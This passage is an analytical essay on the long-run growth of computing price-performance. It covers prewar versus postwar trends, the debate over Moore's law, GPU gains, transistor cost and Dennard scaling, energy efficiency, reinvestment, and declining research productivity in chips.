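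The prewar figure of 0.6% a year has a standard error of 1.0 percentage points, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, 2.6% a year, price-performance would have taken 27 years to double. The interval doesn't cover every possible error, since few of the early prices and speeds are reliable. But only very large errors could remove the break between prewar and postwar growth. Even a 100-fold rise in price-performance between 1900 and 1945 would have meant growth of only 10% a year, less than a quarter of the postwar rate.

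Moravec and Kurzweil report much faster prewar progress than Nordhaus does. Moravec puts the gain in calculating speed over manual methods at a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, a doubling every four years, whereas Nordhaus found that the best prewar machines were only ten to 100 times as fast as manual calculation. Kurzweil's doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950 implies a gain of about 10,000-fold in price-performance. Nordhaus's rates imply a gain of about 12-fold over the same period, nearly all of it after 1945.

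The choice of dates explains part of Kurzweil's higher rate, because an average over 1910 to 1950 combines a long stretch of slow growth with a few years of very fast growth. But the dates can't explain a gap as wide as that between 12 and 10,000, which must come mostly from differences in the machines and how the authors measured them. Moravec's figures still show a marked change, with a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, or a doubling every two years. All three authors agree that growth was faster after the war than before it, but they disagree about whether the earlier period belongs to the same trend.

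The first electronic computers were a much bigger advance in speed than in price-performance. In Nordhaus's data, the typical machine of the 1940s was about 94 times as fast as the typical machine of 1900 to 1939, but computation was less than four times cheaper because the new machines cost so much. The main change in price-performance was in its growth rate afterwards.

Several things changed at about the same time, so the date alone can't identify the cause. Engineers replaced moving parts with vacuum tubes, developed computers that could store their own programs, and worked on urgent military problems. Rapid growth continued from tubes to chips, which is evidence against an explanation that applies only to silicon, but not against one that applies to electronics in general, since all the later technologies are electronic too.

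The prewar calculator industry is also evidence against the idea that competition and reinvestment are enough to produce rapid growth. Several firms sold rival machines, and by Nordhaus's estimate manufacturers made about 6,700 devices in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. If firms spent some of their growing revenue on better designs, those designs had little effect on the price of computation. They may have made calculators more accurate or easier to use, which the index doesn't measure. But the operator's hands still limited the speed of calculation, and more investment in gears and keyboards could do little to change that.

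### Following a function instead of a device

Koh and Magee (2006) studied functions rather than devices, so their data could continue after a device such as the vacuum tube fell out of use. They divided information technology into storing information, transmitting it and transforming it, with calculation as an example of the last. For each function they chose measures that apply to any device, such as calculations per second per dollar, so that an adding machine and a microprocessor can appear in the same series. They collected more than a century of data.

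The method distinguishes improvement in a particular device from improvement in the task it performs. Improvements in mechanical calculators stopped mattering once electronic computers replaced them, but calculation kept getting cheaper. Koh and Magee found that progress in all three functions was generally continuous, whichever device dominated. They concluded that long-term forecasts are more reliable for functions than for individual technologies.

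If a price-performance series is continuous across a change of technology, that is weak evidence that its growth rate stayed the same. A new device usually has to offer value close to that of existing ones before many people will buy it, and if it is much better, its seller can keep the price high. Both effects tend to keep the series continuous, whether or not the growth rate changes.

Koh and Magee assumed a constant growth rate, so their method could not reveal a change in slope. Nagy and colleagues analysed the same data and rejected that assumption. They mention the writer Kevin Kelly, who proposed that an "invariant slope" persists through successive technologies and illustrated it with magnetic data storage. Nagy and colleagues' own results support continued growth through changes of technology, but not an invariant slope. Rejecting a constant rate doesn't show whether growth accelerated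 smoothly or had a sharp break in the 1940s, because either can make a long series curve upwards.

### Was the growth exponential at all?

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi argued that the popular versions of Moore's law had never been valid. He did not test Kurzweil's long chart, and most of his data concern Intel's chips and computers made after 1950. But if he was right, the exponential trend would fail in the period for which its supporters think the evidence is best.

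Tuomi's first objection concerns transistor counts. On Intel's microprocessors, these doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. He is right that the growth was irregular and that the popular figure of 18 months is wrong. If counts had doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than it did.

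The long-run average is much closer to Moore's revised forecast. Tuomi's figures of 2,250 transistors in 1971 and 42 million in 2000 give a doubling time of 2.0 years. Some of the irregularity arose because, as Tuomi notes, Intel put some of its processors' fast memory on separate chips for part of the 1990s, so those transistors weren't counted. The objection also has little force against Kurzweil, who had already argued that speed per dollar was a better measure than transistor count.

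Tuomi's figures for speed are more relevant. The MIPS ratings of Intel's processors doubled roughly every three years in their first ten years, then did not rise for about three and a half years after 1982. This supports Nordhaus's finding that progress was slow between 1975 and 1985. But Tuomi found about the same average rate in the following decade, when Nordhaus found the fastest growth. Tuomi's series covers only one company's chips and leaves out their prices, which may explain part of the difference.

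Tuomi also objects that nobody can say how fast computing power has grown, because there is no single definition of it. Benchmarks keep changing, processors suit different tasks, and slower software uses up much of the gain. Moore complained that many things took longer on a newer PC than on his old one. These problems are a good reason to doubt small differences between eras, but not to doubt the growth itself. From 1900 to 1978, Nordhaus's index rose at nearly the same rate as the speed of simple addition, a task that did not change over that period.

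The last objection is about prices. Tuomi reviewed studies in which the quality-adjusted price of computers fell by 20% to 30% a year, and concluded that prices halved every 45 to 32 months. These conversions are wrong. He appears to have used the formula for a yearly rise instead of a yearly fall. A price that falls by 20% a year halves in

ln 2 / −ln(1 − 0.20) = 0.693 / 0.223 = 3.1 years

or about 37 months, and one that falls by 30% a year halves in about 23 months.

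The error affects his conclusion. He cites an estimate by the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues that desktop computer prices fell by 41% a year from 1994 to 1999, and converts it to a halving every 24 months. If the 41% is an ordinary yearly percentage, prices halved every 16 months, slightly faster than the 18 months he was rejecting. The rate was still not constant, since the correct formula shows prices halving only every 42 months from 1976 to 1989. These indexes also cover whole computers, and the price of computation alone has usually fallen faster.

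Kurzweil replied in 2003 by comparing two computers he had used. One, at MIT in 1967, ran at a quarter of one MIPS and cost several million dollars, while the other ran at 1,000 MIPS and cost $2,000. If the first machine cost between $2 million and $10 million, price-performance doubled every 1.5 to 1.6 years between them. The comparison shows that computing became far cheaper, but Tuomi had already accepted that technology had advanced rapidly. He disputed that it had followed a regular exponential path, and two machines can't show that it did, because an exponential curve can always be drawn through two points.

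Kurzweil's example and Nordhaus's data both support the claim that price-performance grew exponentially in the loose sense, meaning that improvements compounded and each decade multiplied it several times over. Strictly, though, exponential growth has a constant rate, and Tuomi is right that computing never had one for long.

### From CPUs to GPUs

The shift to GPUs is the most recent test, and it fits the S-curve model better than the earlier changes do because improvement in the older design slowed before most buyers had moved to the new one. CPU price-performance improved much more slowly after 2005, and GPUs took over much of the work that suited them while their price-performance was still doubling every two to three years.

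Growth slowed, though. FP32 price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, compared with every 1.1 years in Nordhaus's estimate for 1995 to 2006. The newer rate falls between his rates for 1965 to 1975 and 1975 to 1985. Moving from CPUs to GPUs kept price-performance growing quickly for some tasks, but it did not restore the pace of the 1990s.

Switching to a different processor design also produces a one-time gain that can look like steady growth on a chart. On steve.blog, Jurvetson quotes Paul Rhodes, chief executive of Evolved Machines, whose neuron simulations ran 80 times faster when the company moved them to an early Nvidia GPU. If a chart has a CPU at the start of a decade and a GPU at the end, an 80-fold gain looks like a doubling every 1.6 years, even if neither kind of processor improved.

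Only work that can be split into many similar calculations benefits in this way. Neural networks are an excellent fit, which is why Jurvetson thinks AI moved the frontier from Intel to Nvidia. A program that must run its steps one after another gains little from a GPU. The trend has not survived the shift for such programs, because CPUs have improved slowly and no faster-improving technology has replaced them.

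## How much of the improvement comes from shrinking silicon transistors?

Smaller transistors could account for most of the growth in price-performance in the late 1990s, but probably for less than half of the recent gains in GPU speed. Shrinking transistors used to make chips cheaper, faster and more power-efficient at the same time. The speed gains from shrinking faded in the mid-2000s, and engineers have disagreed since about 2012 over whether transistors are still getting cheaper.

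### Why smaller transistors are cheaper

Manufacturers build up chips on a thin disc of silicon, the wafer, and then cut it into pieces. Processing a wafer costs roughly the same however many transistors it holds, so

cost per transistor = processing cost per mm² of wafer ÷ transistors per mm²

Only the area of working chips counts, because manufacturers scrap defective ones. Engineers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node and name it after a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), although recent names no longer match any real dimension.

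Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, used this identity to calculate how fast costs should fall. Each new node typically made the smallest features 30% narrower, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Suppose processing costs 10 cents per mm² and the older chip has a million transistors per mm², so a million transistors cost 10 cents. The next node fits about two million into the same area, so a million cost 5 cents if the processing cost per mm² stays the same. The cost per transistor then falls by 21% a year with a new node every three years, or by 29% a year with one every two years.

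Processing costs per mm² stayed roughly constant for decades. New nodes needed more expensive equipment, but manufacturers offset this by moving to larger wafers and scrapping fewer chips. They last moved to a larger size, 300 mm across, in about 2002. The industry expected to move to 450 mm wafers about ten years later but never did.

Intel's figures show what happened to costs after that last move. In 2015 the company published an index of its manufacturing costs, with every item set to 1 at the 130 nm node. Flamm read these values from its chart:

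| Year | Node | Processing cost per mm² | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2004 | 90 nm | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2008 | 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Between the first two nodes, the area per transistor fell by 38% and the cost per unit of area rose by 9%, so the cost per transistor fell to 1.09 × 0.62 = 0.68 of its earlier level, instead of to half. Over the whole period it fell by about 17% a year, so the number of transistors a dollar bought doubled every 3.8 years. Flamm suspects that Intel smoothed the data, because the area per transistor shrank by the same 38% at five nodes in a row. The figures probably also leave out research and development costs.

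Smaller transistors account for about two-thirds of the fall in chip prices from 1974 to 1995, measured on a logarithmic scale. The quality-adjusted prices of microprocessors and of DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's main memory, fell by about 30% a year, while the predicted fall from shrinking alone was 21%. For DRAM, Flamm attributes the difference to better design. Engineers built memory cells in three dimensions and packed them more tightly, so a chip with four times the memory was only about 1.4 times as large. Shrinking alone would have made it twice as large.

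### Dennard scaling

Smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power. The rule that describes this takes its name from Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM. Suppose that a new node shrinks every dimension of a transistor by 30% and that engineers also lower the voltage by 30%:

1. The transistor switches in 30% less time, so the chip's clock can run about 1.4 times as fast.
2. The energy per switch depends on the transistor's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage. It falls to 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.34 of its earlier value.
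3. Power is the energy per switch multiplied by the number of switches per second. It falls to 0.34 × 1.43 = 0.49, or about half.
4. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area and each uses half the power, so the chip gets no hotter.

A chip of the same size could therefore perform about 2.9 times as many transistor switches per second using the same power. If processing costs stayed constant, it also cost no more to make. With a new node every two years, as in the late 1990s, price-performance would double every 1.3 years. Nordhaus measured a doubling every 1.1 years from 1995 to 2006, so shrinking could account for most of that growth if designers turned all the extra switching into useful work. With a new node every three years, the same calculation gives a doubling every 1.9 years, but Nordhaus found one only every 3.2 years from 1975 to 1985, so shrinking did not guarantee growth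 as fast as it allowed.

Dennard scaling failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. At very low voltages, a transistor no longer switches off completely, so current leaks through it when it is idle. If the voltage stays fixed, a new node cuts the energy per switch by only 30%. Doubling the number of transistors and running them 1.4 times as fast doubles the heat from each mm² of chip. Even if the clock speed stays the same, the heat rises by about 40%.

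This is why clock speeds stalled in about 2004. Flamm tracked how quickly Intel's desktop processors ran single tasks from the SPEC benchmarks. Their speed rose by about 60% a year from 1995 to 2000 and by a third a year from 2000 to 2004. From 2005 to 2016 it rose by only 17% a year on integer programs and 25% on floating-point ones.

Extra cores made up for only part of this, because their benefit depends on how much of a program can run on several cores at once (Amdahl's law). If 90% of the work can be split up, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast, and an unlimited number would make it only ten times as fast. Heat also limits the number of cores. Researchers whom Flamm cites projected that by 2018 as much as half of a chip might have to stay switched off at any moment, a problem they called dark silicon.

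After the speed gains ended, CPUs improved about as fast as transistors got cheaper. Coyle and Hampton's doubling time of 3.4 years for 2005 to 2015 is close to the 3.8 years for Intel's transistors per dollar.

### Cost per transistor since 28 nanometres

GPU designers began using the 28 nm node in 2011. Sources disagree about whether transistors have become cheaper since then. Nvidia, AMD and many other companies design chips but pay a separate manufacturer, called a foundry, to make them. Several of these companies complained publicly that their costs per transistor were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD skipped the next node and waited five years before moving their GPUs to 14 and 16 nm. A marketing director at Samsung's foundry said that transistors at 14 nm cost more than before. In Intel's index, however, the cost per transistor fell by 22% a year between 2012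 and 2014.

Part of the disagreement is over which costs to include. Flamm cites estimates that the cost of designing an advanced chip rose from less than $30 million at 90 nm to $170 million at 28 to 32 nm and $270 million at 14 to 16 nm. A $270 million design adds $2.70 to the cost of each chip if a company makes 100 million of them, and $270 if it makes one million. A new node can therefore save money for a company that sells huge numbers of phone chips but raise costs for a smaller company. Flamm thinks charts showing higher costs below 28 nm probably include these fixed expenses, which are not part of a foundry's processing costs.

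For some buyers, the 28 nm process remained the cheapest choice for years. Eben Upton, a founder of the small-computer maker Raspberry Pi, said in 2019 that it had the lowest cost per transistor and would continue to for the foreseeable future, according to a reader's comment on 3dtested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*.

Memory prices avoid some of these problems because DRAM chips are standard products that manufacturers make in very large numbers. A South Korean index of DRAM export prices fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by about 2% a year until 2016. Weaker competition may have contributed to the change, since three companies accounted for more than 80% of DRAM sales by 2011. But memory makers were also telling investors that shrinking had become harder.

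The latest prices are for wafers from TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Reports from 2025, summarised by TrendForce, disagree about how much the price rises from 3 nm to 2 nm. One put a 3 nm wafer at around $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer at $30,000 or more, a rise of at least 50%. Another put 3 nm wafers at $25,000 to $27,000 and 2 nm wafers at about $30,000, a rise of 10% to 20%. The cost per transistor falls only if transistors per mm² rise by a larger percentage than the wafer price. PhoneArena concludes that a 50% price rise would make 2 nm the first major new node to increase the cost per transistor, but that a much smaller rise would not. Even at the lower estimate, transistors per mm² would have to more than double for the cost per transistor to halve, as it used to.

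Wafers have also become more expensive at existing nodes, where the number of transistors does not change. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) attributes the expected 3 nm increase to demand exceeding TSMC's capacity. Added to the higher estimate for 2025, that increase would bring the price of a 3 nm wafer to between $29,000 and $31,000, about what a 2 nm wafer was expected to cost. TSMC reportedly plans to raise prices at its advanced nodes by another 5% to 10% in 2027, with a further 10% to 15% for customers who want extra capacity (Shilov, *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, 2026). By November, Taiwanese chip designers were receiving notice of higher foundry prices from early 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). Higher demand raises these prices even when TSMC's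 own costs don't rise.

The price of the wafer makes little difference to buyers of AI chips. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², so at $30,000 it costs 42 cents per mm². An 800 mm² chip, close to the largest that current equipment can print, would use about $340 worth of silicon before allowing for defects and wasted edges. Most of the H100's $28,000 price therefore pays for other things, including memory, assembly and Nvidia's profit, and the cost per transistor matters much more for cheap chips.

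### Where the GPU gains came from

Nvidia's own account gives shrinking a small share of the credit. Its chief scientist, Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, compares the K20X of 2012 with the B200 of 2024. The speed at which a single GPU could run AI models rose from about 4 trillion to 20,000 trillion operations per second, or roughly 5,000-fold. The factors he lists multiply to 4,800. Because they multiply, the last column compares their logarithms:

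| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32 | 41% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process, 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 8% |
| Larger chips | 2 | 8% |

The gain from the manufacturing process alone equals a doubling every 7.6 years. Recent gains from the process have also been small. Dally's newer account describes a further gain of almost fivefold on top of the 1,000-fold gain in NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). Halving the length of numbers again contributed a factor of 2, joining two chips into one GPU another factor of 2, and the manufacturing process a factor of 1.2. Joining two chips uses twice as much silicon, so it does little for performance per dollar.

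Most of the other gains will be hard to repeat. The length of each number has shrunk from 32 bits to 4 and can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues call continued gains from this source implausible. Sparsity can provide further gains only if AI models still work well with more of their numbers set to zero.

The gain from complex instructions has a clearer limit. In Dally's example, fetching and decoding an instruction and its data uses 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 20 times as much as the 1.5 picojoules used by the simplest multiplication and addition. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers does far more work for the same overhead, which then adds only about a fifth to the energy. Removing that remaining overhead would save less than 20%. Dally still expects another tenfold improvement in efficiency from better sparsity,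 better number formats and less movement of data. A tenfold gain could sustain a doubling of performance every two years for less than seven years.

Independent data confirm that Nvidia's headline figure depends heavily on shorter number formats. At the rate of Del Sozzo and colleagues' trend, FP32 speed grows about 150-fold in 12 years. Dally's factors multiply to 75 without number formats and sparsity. Part of the gap arises because the FP32 speeds of newer GPUs are for TF32, a format that keeps only 19 bits of each number despite its name.

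However, Dally's factor of 3 probably understates how much shrinking contributed. The circuits that carry out complex instructions need transistors, and shrinking made room for many of them. In Intel's index, transistors per mm² rose almost fourfold between 32 nm and 14 nm, a smaller step than the one from 28 nm to 4 nm. In his slides, Dally lists the factors but doesn't explain how he separated them.

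Other analyses give more credit to manufacturing. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that 16-bit speed grew by 36% a year, with further gains from tensor cores and special number formats. He attributes this growth to higher transistor counts and better manufacturing as well as to specialised design. Growth of 36% a year compounds to about 40-fold over 12 years, which on a logarithmic scale is a little over 40% of the growth in Dally's comparison. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), based on more than 4,000 CPUs and GPUs, ranks higher clock speeds as the main cause of GPU gains, followed by larger chips and higher power use. Its data end before most of the AI features in Dally's list became common.

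AMD's server CPUs improved slowly despite using TSMC's shrinking transistors, so smaller transistors alone were not enough to make chips improve as fast as GPUs did. But we can't use CPUs to estimate how much shrinking contributed to GPU progress, because GPUs make much better use of extra transistors.

### Energy use as a check

Unlike prices, energy use doesn't reflect demand or profit margins, so it can help to show whether the slowdown in the 2000s had a physical cause. Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, is the observation that computations per joule doubled about every 1.57 years from the 1940s onwards. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey looked separately at the years after 2000 and found a doubling every 2.6 years. At that rate, efficiency rises 14-fold in a decade, compared with about 83-fold at the older rate.

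Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, and the arithmetic supports this. Under full Dennard scaling, each new node makes switching 2.9 times as efficient, so efficiency doubles every 1.3 years if nodes arrive every two years, and every 1.9 years if they arrive every three. The historical rate lies between these. If voltage stops falling and nodes arrive every two years, efficiency doubles only every 3.9 years. Efficiency improved somewhat faster than that after 2000, as expected if voltages kept falling slowly and designers found other savings.

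More recent estimates vary with the hardware and the number format:

| Hardware | Period | Doubling time of computations per joule (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, Koomey | 1940s to about 2000 | 1.57 |
| Computers, Koomey | After 2000 | 2.6 |
| Most efficient supercomputers, Prieto and colleagues | 2008–2023 | 2.29 |
| Leading AI chips in FP16, Epoch AI | Up to 2024 | 2.0 |
| Fastest Nvidia GPU of each year in FP16, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 1.57 |

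*Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) is the newest revision of the law. It also reports that supercomputer performance doubled every 1.85 years, faster than efficiency, so the machines used increasing amounts of power. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient supercomputer went from 4.5 to 65 billion operations per second per watt between late 2013 and 2023, doubling roughly every 2.6 years, with little improvement in the last few rankings.

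The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the improvement at 40% a year, a rate Epoch still used in 2026. Nvidia's fastest GPUs matched Koomey's original rate, but that includes gains from a one-time switch from FP32 to FP16 and from the introduction of tensor cores. The 2019 study of CPUs and GPUs found that GPU efficiency in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic doubled only every three to four years, about what shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage would produce.

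Estimates of how much improvement remains differ widely. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the practical minimum for today's type of transistor at about 100 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per operation. The H100 uses about 700 femtojoules in FP16, so only a sevenfold gain would be left. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates a 50% chance that progress will stop after about a 200-fold gain over the H100, which would take until about 2040 at the rate Prieto and colleagues found. The 100-femtojoule minimum can't apply to every kind of arithmetic, because a 5 nm test chip that Dally describes already uses only about 10 femtojoules per operation with 4-bit numbers, half of them zero.

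### Did the material matter after all?

Growth in computing price-performance now tracks the shrinking of transistors less closely than it used to. Transistors per dollar doubled every 3.8 years at Intel between 2002 and 2014, and probably more slowly at the foundries since then. FP32 price-performance for GPUs still doubled about every 2.5 years, because designers found better ways to use transistors. CPUs offered fewer such opportunities, and their price-performance growth slowed to about the rate at which transistors got cheaper, then fell below it.

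The slowdown is therefore evidence that the growth rate depends at least partly on the technology. Chip makers kept paying for new nodes after 2004, but they could not keep lowering the voltage at which transistors work. GPUs only partly offset the slowdown.

Silicon explains only part of the trend. Price-performance doubled every 1.5 years in the decade after 1945, when computers ran on vacuum tubes. Solar panels, which are also usually silicon, have improved much more slowly than chips. Chips improved faster because engineers could keep making transistors smaller, which made them cheaper, faster and more power-efficient each time.

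The industry's spending and planning also helped determine how soon each new node arrived, although physics determined how much it could deliver. In the mid-1990s the interval between nodes fell from three years to two, after American chip makers had begun coordinating their research to bring out new nodes faster. Flamm argues that no law of physics required Moore's timetable, and that companies kept to it largely because they expected their competitors to do so.

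## How can reinvested gains sustain an exponential trend?

Reinvestment can keep price-performance growing exponentially only if research spending also keeps growing, because each doubling takes more research than the last. The growth rate also depends on how buyers respond to lower prices, and a small change in that response can lengthen the doubling time from two years to four.

In this explanation, cheaper computing makes new uses worthwhile, so buyers spend more on it. Firms put some of the extra revenue into research and factories, which make computing cheaper again. Jensen Huang described part of this loop in February 2026, when Nvidia announced record results. "In this new world of AI, compute is revenues," he said, according to Fortune (2026). AI companies need chips to produce tokens, the pieces of text they charge for, and the income from tokens pays for more chips.

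### Do lower prices raise revenue?

Cheaper computing raises revenue only if buyers respond strongly enough. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage rise in the quantity sold when the price falls by 1%. If the price of a computation halves, the quantity sold is multiplied by 2^ε and total spending by 2^(ε − 1). Spending therefore rises by 7% if ε is 1.1, but falls by 7% if ε is 0.9, leaving the industry with less money for research.

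Some recent evidence comes from AI services, a major use of new chips. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many AI models. Good models tend to be expensive and popular, which hides the effect of price on demand, so the researchers compared companies that sold the same open-source model at different prices. They estimated an elasticity of 1.08, or 1.11 after allowing for lasting differences between the sellers.

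Both estimates are probably too high for the market as a whole. A seller that cuts its price attracts customers from rivals offering the same model, which wouldn't happen if every seller cut its price. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the response doesn't come from customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues conclude that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

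The long run may be different, since companies take time to find uses for a cheaper product. The lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years. But customers moved to better models, so the average price paid per token stayed roughly the same, while the number of tokens sold grew enormously. These figures don't show how much of that growth came from lower prices and how much from more capable models.

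US investment figures have the same problem. Between 1995 and 2002, private spending on computers and peripherals rose by 15% while the official price index fell by a factor of five. If lower prices caused all of the extra spending, the elasticity was 1 + ln 1.15 / ln 5, or about 1.09. But the US economy grew by about 43% in dollar terms, and if computer spending would otherwise have kept pace, the elasticity was only about 0.87. The period also ends just after the dot-com crash, which makes demand look weaker than it usually was.

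Chip revenue has grown over the long run, whatever the cause. According to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), chip manufacturing became a larger part of the US economy even as the US share of world chip output fell from the vast bulk in 1965 to about a third in the early 2000s. Chip manufacturing must therefore have grown even faster relative to the world economy. Digitimes reports an industry forecast of $975 billion in world chip sales in 2026, up from $772 billion in 2025.

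### How much do firms reinvest?

TSMC, which manufactures chips, and Nvidia, which designs them, reinvest differently. The TSMC figures come from its accounts and January 2026 earnings call, and the Nvidia figures come from NVIDIA (2026).

| | TSMC, 2025 | Nvidia, year to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | NT$3,809 billion | $215.9 billion |
| Growth in revenue | 32% | 65% |
| Research spending | NT$246 billion | $18.5 billion |
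| Growth in research spending | 21% | 43% |
| Research as a share of revenue | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Research share a year earlier | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| Capital spending | NT$1,300 billion ($40.9 billion) | $6.0 billion |
| Capital spending as a share of revenue | 34% | 3% |

Higher revenue led to more research spending at both companies, but that spending grew more slowly than revenue. Nvidia also returned $41.1 billion to shareholders, more than twice its research budget. It could have paid for much more research, so a shortage of money didn't limit its research spending. This doesn't settle whether rivals force companies like Nvidia to reinvest.

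Spending has risen further in 2026. In January, TSMC set a capital budget of $52 billion to $56 billion for the year. By October the budget was $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Zhang in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. That is 47% to 56% more than in 2025. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC also raised its forecast for sales growth to 44%, so capital spending is growing slightly faster than revenue. Research spending has grown more slowly. It was NT$42.9 billion in January and February, only about 4% above the average pace of 2025, though two months of spending don't reliably predict the full year.

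Nvidia expected operating expenses of about $7.7 billion for the quarter to April 2026. Research made up 80% of these expenses in the previous year. If that share held, Nvidia would have spent about $6.2 billion on research in the quarter, compared with $5.5 billion in the quarter before. Its revenue has grown much faster, reaching $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier.

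Some of the money in the loop comes from chip makers and governments rather than satisfied customers. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia spent $17.5 billion on shares that aren't publicly traded, and it announced an investment in Anthropic, an AI company that uses Nvidia's chips. When a chip maker finances its own customers, its sales can exceed what the final users of computing are willing to pay. Governments can also fund research before a commercial market exists, as they did for some of the earliest electronic computers.

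### Rock's law

Reinvested gains have to pay for factories as well as research. Rock's law, named after the venture capitalist Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a rise of about 19% a year. Chips can still get cheaper if a factory's output of computing grows faster than its cost. For example, if each new factory costs twice as much as one from four years earlier but produces four times as much computing, the factory cost per unit of computing halves.

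As factory costs rise, a company needs more revenue to stay in the business. If factory costs follow Rock's law and the industry's sales grow by less than 19% a year, each factory costs a larger share of sales, and the industry can afford fewer of them.

Rock's law has not held as reliably as Moore's law. Factory costs appeared to level off in the late 1990s. A leading factory cost about $14 billion by 2015, and doubling every four years under Rock's law would have raised that to about $94 billion by 2026. TSMC's entire 2026 capital budget is smaller than that, even though the company has nearly 25 building projects under way. Five years of spending at the 2026 rate would average about $12 billion per project.

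### Is research getting less productive?

More research spending makes computing cheaper only if the research succeeds. The best-known study of this step, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep the technology growing at the same percentage rate forever.

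For chips, they measured growth by the number of transistors on a chip, and research effort by the total research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 companies that make chip-manufacturing equipment, including firms that later disappeared. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, which also research other things, they estimated spending on chips from the share of each company's patents that were in semiconductors.

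They then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. If spending rises tenfold while wages rise fivefold, research effort doubles. The adjustment also gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as they are paid less.

Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a logarithmic growth rate of 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell to about one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, declining 6.8% a year and so halving roughly every ten years. The 2020 version of the study gives the same 18-fold figure.

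The size of the fall depends on which research counts:

| Measure of research effort | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| All firms weighted by the chip share of their patents | 8-fold | −4.8% |
| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer firms | 11-fold | −5.6% |
| All research by chip firms, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | −7.6% |
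| Intel only | 347-fold | −13.6% |

The Intel figure is misleading because the 347-fold rise mostly reflects Intel's own growth. Intel was a new company in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research. Every measure of the whole industry shows a large fall, though the smallest fall is less than a third of the largest.

Bloom and colleagues assumed that growth was a steady 35% a year instead of measuring it in each period. All of the estimated fall in research productivity therefore comes from the rise in research effort. If growth slowed towards the end, productivity fell more than they estimated. If they missed some research from the early years, it fell less. For example, if the true effort in 1971 was twice their estimate, the fall was ninefold instead of 18-fold.

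The choice of transistor counts as the measure matters more for the question of price-performance. Some chip research aims to save power or improve reliability, and transistor counts wouldn't reflect success at either. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in the innovation research newsletter What's New Under the Sun, accepts this objection but argues that it can't explain the whole fall in research productivity. For productivity to have stayed constant, the share of research aimed at fitting more transistors on a chip would have had to drop from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015.

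### DeLong's objection

The economist Brad DeLong thinks the study starts from the wrong baseline by treating exponential growth as the normal result of constant effort. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, was responding to an earlier draft, which put the rise in research effort at 25-fold. He counted 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, a total increase of about 32 million times. Because the latest doubling added vastly more transistors than the first, he did not find it surprising that it took 25 times as many researchers.

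A doubling every two years gives 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014, not 25, but his argument still holds. Chips became about three million times as dense while research effort rose 18-fold. Measured by the number of transistors each researcher added to a chip per year, research therefore became about 165,000 times as productive.

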